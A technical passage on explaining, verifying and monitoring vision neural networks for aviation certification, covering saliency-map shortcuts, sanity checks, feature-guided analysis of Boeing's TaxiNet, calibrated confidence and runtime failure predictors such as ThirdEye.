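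None of these maps shows the brightness shortcut well. Suppose the "tank" score is the average of n pixel values. Then ∂g/∂xᵢ = 1/n for every pixel, and the gradient map is uniform. Occlusion lowers the score most where the rectangle covers something bright, so on a day picture it would mark the sky. An engineer would see that the tank had little influence, but would probably blame the sky instead of the brightness. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that LIME has a similar limit, because greyed-out patches can't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Darkening the whole picture and running the network again would be a better test.

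### The husky and the traffic cone

The best-known success of these methods involved a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

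They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the ten were wrong: a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the test was easy because snow is visible and has a name, and almost half the students had already thought of it. The students also judged only a faulty model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a sound one too.

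The aircraft detector identified a traffic cone on the ground as a helicopter. Daedalean had trained the network with pictures of Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tapering mast shaped rather like a cone. Cima and colleagues present this as the kind of unwanted link that explanation methods can identify, and write that these methods could have helped to explain why the network consistently made this mistake. But they show only a resemblance between two pictures, which a person could have noticed without any explanation method.

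The resemblance suggests an experiment in which engineers hide the mast in pictures of R66s, check whether the detector's confidence drops sharply, and then do the same with helicopters that have differently shaped masts. If confidence drops sharply only for the R66, the data requirements should include more types of helicopter, as well as pictures of cones labelled as background.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

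What an explanation has to show depends on whether the detector was right. Cima and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Case | What happened | What the explanation should show |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | The detector found a real aircraft | The aircraft triggered the detection, not its surroundings |
| False positive | It reported an aircraft where there was none | Which part of the picture triggered it, and whether the error is systematic |
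| False negative | It missed a real aircraft | Why there was no detection |
| True negative | It correctly reported nothing | Where the confidence came closest to the threshold, and whether pictures with similar activations are also empty |

A true positive is the easiest result to explain. The system can show the pilot an enlarged cut-out of the detected object, and if there is an aircraft in it, no further explanation is needed. A false positive also has a bounding box that can be examined.

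Most methods explain what caused a detection, but a missed aircraft leaves no box or cut-out for them to analyse. In flight, nobody may know that an aircraft was missed. During development, the labels show where the aircraft was, so engineers can compute a map for the low confidence at that spot. They can also cover the cloud behind the aircraft and see whether the confidence rises. However, the network may have missed a white glider because the training set had no white gliders, and no map of the picture can show that.

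Misses can also be the most dangerous errors. Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced loss of the detection function while another aircraft poses a threat as Hazardous for the version that only advises a pilot, and as Catastrophic for an autonomous aircraft. They rate false alerts from ground traffic during take-off and landing as Major. The tracker can make up for a few missed pictures, but a shortcut can cause misses that last for a whole encounter. If the network fails on aircraft seen against forest, and the other aircraft stays in front of the forest, the network will keep missing it.

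### Checking the explanation method

In a picture of an aircraft against a clear sky, only the aircraft has sharp edges, so a program that traced edges would mark it accurately without using the network at all. The fact that a saliency map looks convincing is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that such an edge tracer would fail. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change drastically. The second shuffles the labels in the training data and trains the same type of network on them. That network could only memorise its examples. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on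 new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. It discards negative values while working back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer no longer matched the original.

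*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the original test depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains only one object, any map has little else to mark. Guided backpropagation passed modified tests in which each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. For the aircraft detector, this suggests testing maps on pictures that also contain a bird or a balloon, because the original test is unreliable when the aircraft is alone in the sky.

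These experiments used classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the weight test on three networks that draw boxes around objects, using four saliency methods and 15 pictures. They scored each combination by how clearly the map changed when they randomized the weights. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two of the methods and only 1 with the other two, which produced checkerboard patterns. The ranking isn't reliable, because it rests on 15 pictures and a partly subjective score. Still, the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method, so a company can't assume that a method that did well on somebody else's network will do well on its own.

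Cima and colleagues turn the 2018 tests into requirements. They suggest that a company ask for four things before it chooses a saliency method:

1. The maps depend on the model, so those from an untrained network look and measure differently.
2. The maps depend on the data, so they change when the network learns from randomised data.
3. The method makes no use of the correct answers, directly or indirectly.
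4. The maps behave sensibly on the development data. For example, they are strongest around the objects and weak elsewhere, possibly in proportion to the confidence.

If the network relies on the background, an accurate map will fail the fourth requirement because it marks the background, while the edge tracer will pass. A company should therefore check that a method meets the first three requirements before applying the fourth, and then treat a failure as a possible fault in the network. Otherwise it could reject the only method that found the shortcut.

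### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A method can pass all these checks and still not help an engineer find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the background. The saliency maps showed this too.

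The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate whether they would recommend a model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps marked the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. When the fault was wrong labels in the training data, the median ratings fell to 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because people could see the answers were wrong.

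*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, examines the harder case in which the engineer doesn't know what to look for. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to a single class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class with the signal. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10%.

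They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. On dog photographs with a tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The sound network ignored the tag, yet its maps scored 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. For the blurred background, no method was reliable even on pictures that contained the blur.

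*Feature salience* (2026) similarly finds, in experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. A bright logo or a sharp horizon might therefore dominate an aircraft detector's explanation maps whether or not the network uses it.

The 2022 work also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some had a warning about possible shortcuts and some did not. The table gives the median ratings:

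| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how sensitive an answer is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example pictures. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and they did so only after a warning. Without the warning, all three explanations lowered the rating from 4 to 3, which is hesitation rather than rejection. The influential training pictures produced a 3 in every column, so they didn't help people tell the models apart.

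Even without the tag, however, the saliency maps did contain some trace of the fault. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four saliency methods, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. In practice, though, an engineer usually has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

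### Searching many pictures at once

More recent methods require less guesswork from the engineer. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines each saliency map with a second program that divides the picture into meaningful regions. This produces a table of how strongly each kind of region influenced the answers, which revealed shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures. For the aircraft detector, a high value for "runway" or "hangar" would be a reason to investigate. The table does not measure the influence of brightness or haze, because they are not regions.

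*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) groups pictures by the shortcuts they seem to involve and where the evidence lies. Its method works on already trained networks, and the paper also examines whether intervening in the marked regions can change their performance. Grouping could save engineers a great deal of work, because they can't look through tens of thousands of maps but could examine a few suspicious groups. Someone who knows the task still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut or just difficult pictures.

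*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that could help explain why a detector misses aircraft. In its example, a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures, and classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. The method traced the error to the patch by finding the training pictures that most influenced the answer, and then the pixels that mattered within them. A Grad-CAM map of the misclassified picture could not reveal this cause, because the patch wasn't in that picture. A detector that misses every helicopter without a certain logo would have the same kind of fault. The demonstration used an artificial patch and only two classes, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on the subtler patterns in aerial pictures.

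Once a team has found a shortcut, it can collect better data or use explanation-guided learning, which corrects the network during training when its explanations mark the wrong region. This training can improve the explanation maps without changing the network's behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) provides a benchmark that checks both. It places items of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and adds one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that goes with the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of training cases, but in only 10% of test cases, which is chance level with ten types of clothing. A network that still depends on the shortcut will therefore do badly on the test, however sensible its maps look.

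Daedalean could do something similar by pasting the same helicopter onto sky, forest and snow at several levels of brightness and measuring how often the detector misses it. This would test only the conditions somebody chose to vary, but each miss would be direct evidence of a fault, without anyone having to interpret a map.

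## A taxiing aircraft: tying requirements to features inside the network

Engineers write requirements about features people can name, such as a visible centre line or a shadow on the runway, but saliency maps mark pixels. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in a network's activations. Their main test case was TaxiNet, a Boeing research network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the centre line.

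### What TaxiNet has to get right

TaxiNet takes a picture of the runway and outputs two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres (the cross-track error) and its angle to the line (the heading error). A controller uses these numbers to steer until the next picture arrives.

*Case Study* (Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues) describes a 24-layer version of the network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a flight simulator as input. Five of the layers are convolutional, and three near the end are dense, which means that each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The dense layers have 100, 50 and 10 units.

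Domain experts count an output as correct if it is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the true values. The average errors on test pictures were 0.37 metres and 1.6 degrees, well within those limits, but averages don't show the conditions in which the network fails. Such failures would matter in the experimental auto-taxi system that Boeing has studied with EASA. That system is classed as Level 2A because the AI steers the aircraft while the crew monitor it and can override it.

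### From labelled pictures to rules

Feature-guided analysis has four steps:

1. List the features that matter for the task. For TaxiNet, this took several rounds with domain experts and produced ten: centre line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, intersections and objects.
2. Label pictures with them. The researchers labelled 450 test pictures by hand.
3. Run half the pictures through the network and record the activations in the dense layers. For each feature, fit a decision tree that separates pictures with the feature from pictures without it by comparing activations with thresholds. Each path through the tree gives a rule, and the researchers kept only rules that made no mistakes on these pictures.
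4. Test the rules on the other half.

The second step was useful even before anyone looked inside the network, because it revealed that all 450 pictures showed cloudy daytime scenes with high visibility and no objects on the runway except its lights.

To see how a rule works, take an invented network whose last dense layer has three units, with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃. The tree produces this rule:

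0.8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.3 ⇒ centre line present

One picture gives the activations 1.4, 0.1 and 0.9. Both conditions hold, so the rule predicts a centre line. Another picture gives 1.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Here a₂ is too high, so the rule makes no prediction. Predicting that the line is absent would take a separate rule, and some pictures may satisfy neither rule.

A rule's precision is the share of pictures satisfying it that have the feature. Its recall is the share of pictures with the feature that satisfy it. Suppose 80 of 100 validation pictures show a centre line, and 63 of the 100 satisfy the rule, including 60 that show the line. The rule's precision is 60/63, or about 95%, and its recall is 60/80, or 75%.

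These are some of the results for TaxiNet:

| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Shadow absent | 3 | 97% | 100% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94% | 44% |
| Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 14% | 46% |

Three or four conditions can identify a shadow or a centre line impressively well, given the size of the network. But the rule for an aircraft on the centre line is wrong about six times in seven, even though the network's purpose is to estimate position. This may be because there were few labelled pictures.

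Low recall also limits what engineers can do with an accurate rule. When Gopinath and colleagues applied the centre-line rules to 2,000 test pictures, 1,822 satisfied the rule for "present" and 79 satisfied the rule for "absent". If the 93% precision held for these pictures, about 128 of the 1,822 had no centre line, which is more than the 79 that satisfied the rule for "absent".

### A harder network and later tests

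The second case study used YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects in street scenes. The researchers trained it on nuImages, a public set of 93,000 driving pictures labelled for features such as parked vehicles. They used 2,000 pictures to learn the rules and 2,000 to test them, and searched a layer with 798,720 units. The rules had between 10 and 29 conditions and averaged 74% precision and 32% recall.

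Precision alone can make a rule look better than it is, because a rule that fired at random would be right as often as the feature occurs. The rules for "pedestrian present" and "pedestrian absent" had precisions of 70% and 77%. The precisions of two random rules would add up to 100%, but these add up to 147%, so the rules do contain information about pedestrians. However, a rule that is wrong 30% of the times it fires is weak support for a safety requirement.

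Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate this work in a paper with the same main title, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. They could not rerun the original experiments because TaxiNet is proprietary and the code isn't public, so they wrote their own version and applied it to handwritten digits and images of lymphoma tissue. Precision was above 98% for every feature, while recall averaged 60% for the digits and 46% for the tissue.

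This was an easier test, though, because the features were the digits or lymphoma types that the networks had learned to tell apart, or groups of them, whereas nobody had trained TaxiNet to report shadows. The tissue labels also came from a network's confident answers. The replication showed that the rules depend heavily on the particular trained model, since retraining the lymphoma network on different portions of the data changed average recall by more than 20 percentage points.

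Recall is the easier weakness to fix. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) raise it by joining several rules with "or". In their worked example, 4,000 pictures have the feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false alarms, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221 false alarms. A picture can follow only one path through the tree, so the recalls add up (72.5% + 27.5% = 100%). The combined precision is 4,000/4,252, or 94%. On the digits and the tissue, joining ten rules raised test recall by about 26 and 31 points and lowered precision by less than one point.

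### From a rule to a requirement

The simplest use of the rules is debugging. Engineers can group pictures by feature and compare the errors. TaxiNet did badly on pictures with shadows, dark skid marks or no centre line. Engineers can then use the same rules to find more pictures of shadows in an unlabelled collection for retraining.

A formal check goes further. Engineers take a requirement such as "if the centre line is visible, the estimate stays within certain limits" and replace "centre line is visible" with the rule. The requirement is then a statement about numbers, which a solver can try to prove. Suppose the invented network computes its cross-track estimate, in metres, as

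y = 3a₂ − a₁ + 2

The largest value the rule allows is 3(0.3) − 0.8 + 2 = 2.1, and the smallest is 3(0) − 2 + 2 = 0. The estimate for any picture that satisfies the rule, including pictures nobody has taken yet, must therefore be between 0 and 2.1 metres.

This is a real proof, but it guarantees less than the requirement seems to. It doesn't cover the quarter of centre-line pictures that fail the rule. It also limits the estimate, not the error, so an aircraft 9 metres from the line could still get an estimate of 1 metre. Kadron and colleagues faced this second problem because nobody knows the true position for every possible picture, so they tried to prove only that estimates stay within limits such as 10 metres.

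They also could not do this for Boeing's network, because the solver could not handle its convolutions and activation function. They instead used TinyNet, which shrinks each picture to 16 by 8 brightness values and has only 34 units after the input. They looked for runs of at least five consecutive pictures that satisfied the same rule, and proved the 10-metre limit for 33 of 111 runs.

More recent work on taxiing mostly states requirements in terms of the aircraft's position. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins a controller to a second network that generates runway pictures. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two "latent" variables for other variation in the picture. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also replaces the camera with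 a learned model, and its taxiing case concerns the most important requirement, that the aircraft stays on the runway. But for taxiing it tests only how faithful the model is, and it runs the full verification on an emergency-braking system.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies TaxiNet's output to five bands of position and three of heading. An aircraft more than 8 metres out of position or 35 degrees off heading counts as a failure. These methods can handle a moving aircraft, which a rule about single pictures can't. But a proof that relies on generated pictures is only as reliable as the generator, and an engineer can't write a requirement about shadows if "shadow" is not one of the inputs.

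### Requirements in everyday words

Labelling features by hand is slow, and a vision-language model can do some of the work. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used one called CLIP to check a separate picture classifier. CLIP learned from pictures with captions and represents both as lists of numbers in the same space. The researchers fitted a map r from the classifier's internal representation z to CLIP's, so that they could compare z with words. They write "metallic > ears" when

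cos(r(z), metallic) > cos(r(z), ears)

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This should hold for a picture of a truck. Someone still has to list which concepts belong to each class, but nobody has to label them in every picture.

An earlier paper, *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024), presented a formal language for such statements and a procedure to check them. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* instead describes training an extra component, near the output of an Audi driving network, to recognise a property of the picture. An engineer could then try to prove, for example, that the network never steers sharply left when the road bends sharply right.

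For a taxiing network, one could write "centre line > grass". But this only compares two concepts, and could be true of a picture that shows neither. The check also depends on the map r and on CLIP, which may recognise runway markings much less reliably than trucks. A company would have to validate both before using the result as evidence for certification.

### A feature can be present without being used

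Suppose that in the invented network, a₃ is above 0.5 exactly when there is a shadow on the runway. The rule "a₃ > 0.5 ⇒ shadow present" has perfect precision and recall. Yet a₃ doesn't appear in the formula for y, so the network doesn't use this information about shadows in its estimate.

Hu and colleagues found signs of something similar in a real network. They split the classifier into an encoder, which produces the internal representation, and a final layer, which outputs the label. In about 60% of the misclassifications they analysed, CLIP could still get the right label from the encoder's representation. This suggests that the representation contained the necessary information and the error arose in the final layer.

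Gopinath and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. They made heat maps of the pixels that influenced the units in each rule, and the maps for "centre line present" marked the centre line. This connects the picture to the units, but doesn't show that the units affect the output. The larger errors on pictures with shadows connect the feature to the output, but only by correlation, since shadows might be more common at headings that are difficult anyway.

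An intervention would be better evidence. In a simulator, engineers can produce the same view with and without the shadow and compare the estimates. They can also change the activations directly. For the first picture in the invented example, the estimate is 3(0.1) − 1.4 + 2 = 0.9 metres. Changing a₃ from 0.9 to 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, while changing a₂ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises it to 2.1 metres, so the estimate depends on a₂ and not on a₃.

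In a large network, the result of changing the units in a shadow rule would be harder to interpret. If the change has no effect, other units may carry the same information. A large effect may occur only because the new activations are a combination that no real picture produces. Editing the picture avoids both problems but doesn't show which units are responsible, so engineers who want to trace a requirement into the network need both experiments.

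The desired result depends on the feature. The estimate should depend on the centre line and hardly change with a shadow. A monitor that rejects pictures without a centre line only needs a rule that detects the feature reliably, whether or not the network uses it.

### Evidence for the W-shaped process

The list of features would enter the W-shaped process at the start. EASA notes that some ODD parameters for computer vision need a "semantic approach", meaning that engineers have to define them by meaning rather than by a sensor reading. "Centre line visible" is such a parameter. Gaps in the 450 pictures would lead to new data requirements. Grouping errors by feature would support the verification of learning, where EASA asks for tests based on requirements. Interventions could help show that the network has no unintended behaviour.

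If a company uses a rule as a monitor, the rule's thresholds probably become derived requirements, EASA's term for requirements that arise during development and may not trace back to a higher-level one. The company has to validate these and pass them to the safety assessment. It would also have to test the rules again on the aircraft's computer, because storing weights with fewer digits can push an activation across a threshold. If the company retrained the network, it would have to learn new rules, because the same unit may then respond to something else.

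Even then, much of the network remains untraced. The rules start at the dense layers, so they don't explain how the convolutional layers turn pixels into the dense layers' activations. They make no prediction for some images, and they can't cover a feature that nobody listed.

They also don't connect the network to a safety target. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works on that link for a system that warns taxiing crews when they approach a No Entry sign. The safety assessment rates a lost warning as Minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the learned component. To support a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. Even a perfect score on 225 pictures, half of TaxiNet's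 labelled set, would support only a rate below about 1.3%.

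## Monitoring inputs, outputs and attention during operation

A camera in service may receive inputs unlike those in the development data, so EASA also asks for runtime monitors, components that check inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and flag any that fall outside accepted bounds.

### What EXP-04 to EXP-07 require

Under EXP-04, the system must indicate how much confidence each output deserves, based on actual measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires a check that inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, and EXP-06 requires a check that outputs stay within the performance bounds set for operation. EXP-07 requires a check of the confidence from EXP-04 against a specified level. The results of all three checks go to the recorder.

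For the aircraft detector, the checks might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, range | The aircraft is at least 300 feet above the ground | A condition that nobody listed |
| Inputs, distribution | The share of low-contrast pictures matches the development data | A single strange picture |
| Outputs | A tracked aircraft doesn't jump a kilometre between two pictures | An aircraft that the network never reported |
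| Confidence | "Rotorcraft" passes at 0.9 and fails at 0.4 | A confident mistake |

EXP-06 is the hardest to meet literally, because measuring performance requires the correct answer, which is not available in flight. A monitor can only use substitutes, such as physical plausibility or a second source. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system that uses a network to find the centre line. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far outside the safety margins, if a conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network, or if the images appear to be out of distribution.

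A warning can greatly reduce the severity of a failure. These are the ratings that Cima and colleagues give to a total loss of the aircraft detector:

| Situation | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a pilot, no threat nearby | Minor | Major |
| Advises a pilot, another aircraft is a threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous aircraft, no threat nearby | Minor | Hazardous |
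| Autonomous aircraft, another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The ratings for the advisory version assume that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would without the system. That is optimistic, because a pilot who has relied on a good detector for months may look out of the window less.

### Operating parameters and picture statistics

The simplest input monitor uses values that other instruments already supply, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. Checking a range takes one comparison per value. Checking a distribution requires a record of past inputs, because haze is unusual only when it appears too often, for example on half of a month's flights. Consecutive pictures from one flight show the same weather, so together they count for little more than one sample.

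Other parameters describe the picture itself. Cima and colleagues suggest three:

- Brightness is the average intensity of the pixels. A very high or low value points to over- or underexposure.
- Contrast is the standard deviation of the grey levels.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. The usual formula is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey level k.

If half the pixels in a picture have grey level 100 and half have 200, the average is 150, the standard deviation is 50 and the entropy is 1 bit. A blank grey picture has zero contrast and zero entropy.

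For a detector, it helps to compute these numbers separately for each part of the picture. A 12-megapixel picture contains about 46 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. If the sun makes one tile 130 levels brighter than the rest, the average for the whole picture rises by less than 3 levels out of 255. A check on the whole picture would not flag this change, although the network could miss an aircraft in that tile. A missed aircraft often leaves no detection for the output and confidence checks to examine, so the input monitor may be the only one that can give a warning.

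The monitor should also measure a picture before any automatic correction. Software can brighten a dark picture until it passes the check, but this doesn't restore detail the camera never captured. Cima and colleagues mention that changes in image conditions also caused trouble outside aviation, when Google and its partners deployed a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

Checking each parameter separately misses two further kinds of problem, which *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) helps to identify. The first is a combination of values that are allowed individually but not together. An aircraft may be able to fly at its maximum altitude and at its minimum speed, but not both at once, so a monitor with two separate limits would accept a state outside the ODD. The second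 is an inlier, the paper's term for a value that looks normal but is wrong because of an error such as a mix-up of units. An altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet passes any reasonable range check.

They also show that an ODD can be wrong. In their example, engineers specify a take-off function for speeds up to Mach 0.4, although heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this. A monitor would correctly flag those take-offs as outside the ODD, but the error would be in the requirement.

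### A test that can only reject

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Nobody can describe the distribution of all possible aerial pictures in that many dimensions, so a monitor reduces each picture to a few numbers and checks those. This reduction is a projection π from the space of pictures X to a smaller space F. If a set of pictures D follows the right distribution in X, then π(D) must follow the matching distribution in F, so if π(D) has the wrong distribution, D does too.

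The reverse doesn't hold, because very different pictures can have the same projection. Randomly shuffling the pixels in an ordinary picture of the sky produces coloured noise with exactly the same brightness, contrast and entropy, because none of the three depends on where a pixel is. Computing these measures for each tile would expose this shuffle, but not one that moved pixels only within their tiles.

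A picture that passes may therefore still be wrong, because passing means only that the check found no evidence against it. Adding more parameters makes a wrong picture less likely to pass but never rules it out, so Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the remaining probability that OOD data goes undetected.

### Autoencoders, ensembles and calibrated confidence

Engineers can train an autoencoder to find numbers that describe a picture, instead of choosing them by hand. The first half of this network compresses the picture into a short list of numbers in a narrow middle layer, and the second half approximately rebuilds the picture from them. Training minimises the difference between the original and the copy. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the kinds of picture in the training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. It can pick up patterns that engineers didn't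 think to list, but the numbers in the middle layer usually have no plain meaning.

An ensemble can help detect inputs that are unlike the training data. Engineers train several networks for the same task, for example from different random starting weights, and run all of them on each input. The average of their outputs is the answer, and the spread measures the uncertainty. The networks are likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but they can also make the same mistake. For example, five networks trained to find runways from the same pictures may all have learned to follow the access road.

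The network's own confidence needs no extra model, but it may not mean what it seems to. A classifier typically turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which look like probabilities. They deserve that name only if the network is calibrated:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a network is well calibrated, about 700 of 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. If only 550 are, the network is overconfident. Cima and colleagues report that researchers found neural networks fairly well calibrated in 2005, but that this no longer held for larger networks with newer training methods. Platt scaling, a simple remedy, rescales the confidences using a small model fitted on the validation set.

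Even a well-calibrated network's confidence scores are accurate only on average over the conditions in the data. Suppose three quarters of the detections with a confidence of 0.7 come from clear weather, where 80% are right, and the rest from haze, where 40% are right. Overall, 70% are right (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%), so the network is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level. In a winter when half of these detections come from haze, only 60% are right, but the display still shows 0.7. The confidence check therefore depends on the input check and can't replace it.

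The methods also differ in how much they can tell a person:

| Monitor | Example of its result | What a person can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Operating parameter | Visibility 800 metres, limit 1 kilometre | What is wrong and by how much |
| Image metric | Contrast too low in the left-hand tiles | Where the problem is, and often why, such as glare |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error above its limit | The picture is unusual, for an unknown reason |
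| Ensemble | Five networks give widely different answers | The answer is doubtful, for an unknown reason |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.7 | About three in ten such answers are wrong, in conditions like those in the data |

Monitors that check hand-picked parameters are the easiest for people to interpret, but they cover only the conditions that somebody listed. It therefore makes sense to combine them with monitors that do not depend on such a list, and to use the hand-picked parameters for the explanation when possible. Another option is out-of-model-scope detection, which examines a network's internal features.

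### Predicting a crash from attention maps

Saliency maps can be used for monitoring if a program evaluates them instead of a person. The idea goes back at least to *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), in which researchers trained a second model to predict a steering network's error. This second model predicted failures better from saliency maps than from the camera images.

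Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, developed a version that needs no examples of failure. They tested it in a driving simulator on networks that take a camera picture and output a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. ThirdEye, which calls its saliency maps attention maps, works as follows:

1. Make a map for every picture from normal driving. The method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the picture, computes the gradient of the steering angle for each copy, and averages the results.
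2. Reduce each map to a single score. The researchers tried three scores: the average value of the map, the average change since the previous map, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, would raise a false alarm.
4. While the car drives, compute the score for each new picture and give a warning when it crosses the threshold.

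The tests comprised more than 70 simulations with over 350 failures, some caused by bad weather or darkness and others by faults that the researchers had introduced into the steering networks. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds ahead. A user would also want to know how often the warning came only half a second before the crash.

The baseline was SelfOracle, introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It applies an autoencoder directly to the camera images and had a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. ThirdEye predicted 30% more failures than SelfOracle overall and, on average, 85% more of those caused by faulty networks. This makes sense because on a sunny day the images look normal however badly the network steers, so a monitor that examines only images has little to detect.

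ThirdEye's success doesn't show that its maps explain the steering correctly, because a score only has to change before a crash to be useful. Two of the three scores don't depend on where the attention lies. If a bright patch of the map moves from the lane marking to a tree, the average stays the same and the average change is zero, so only the autoencoder could respond. A driver also couldn't tell from a ThirdEye warning what was wrong.

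Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ThirdEye with two methods that don't use maps, an ensemble of networks and MC-Dropout. MC-Dropout runs a single network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods did better than ThirdEye and SelfOracle, detecting 6% to 15% more failures, and gave warnings several seconds ahead. The ensemble detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. It was also practical to run in real time, whereas computing maps during driving takes a lot of computation. Tonella and Stocco had both worked on ThirdEye, so the comparison did not come from a competing group.

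Both papers use a measure called F₃, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are true) with recall R (the share of failures detected) and gives much more weight to recall:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

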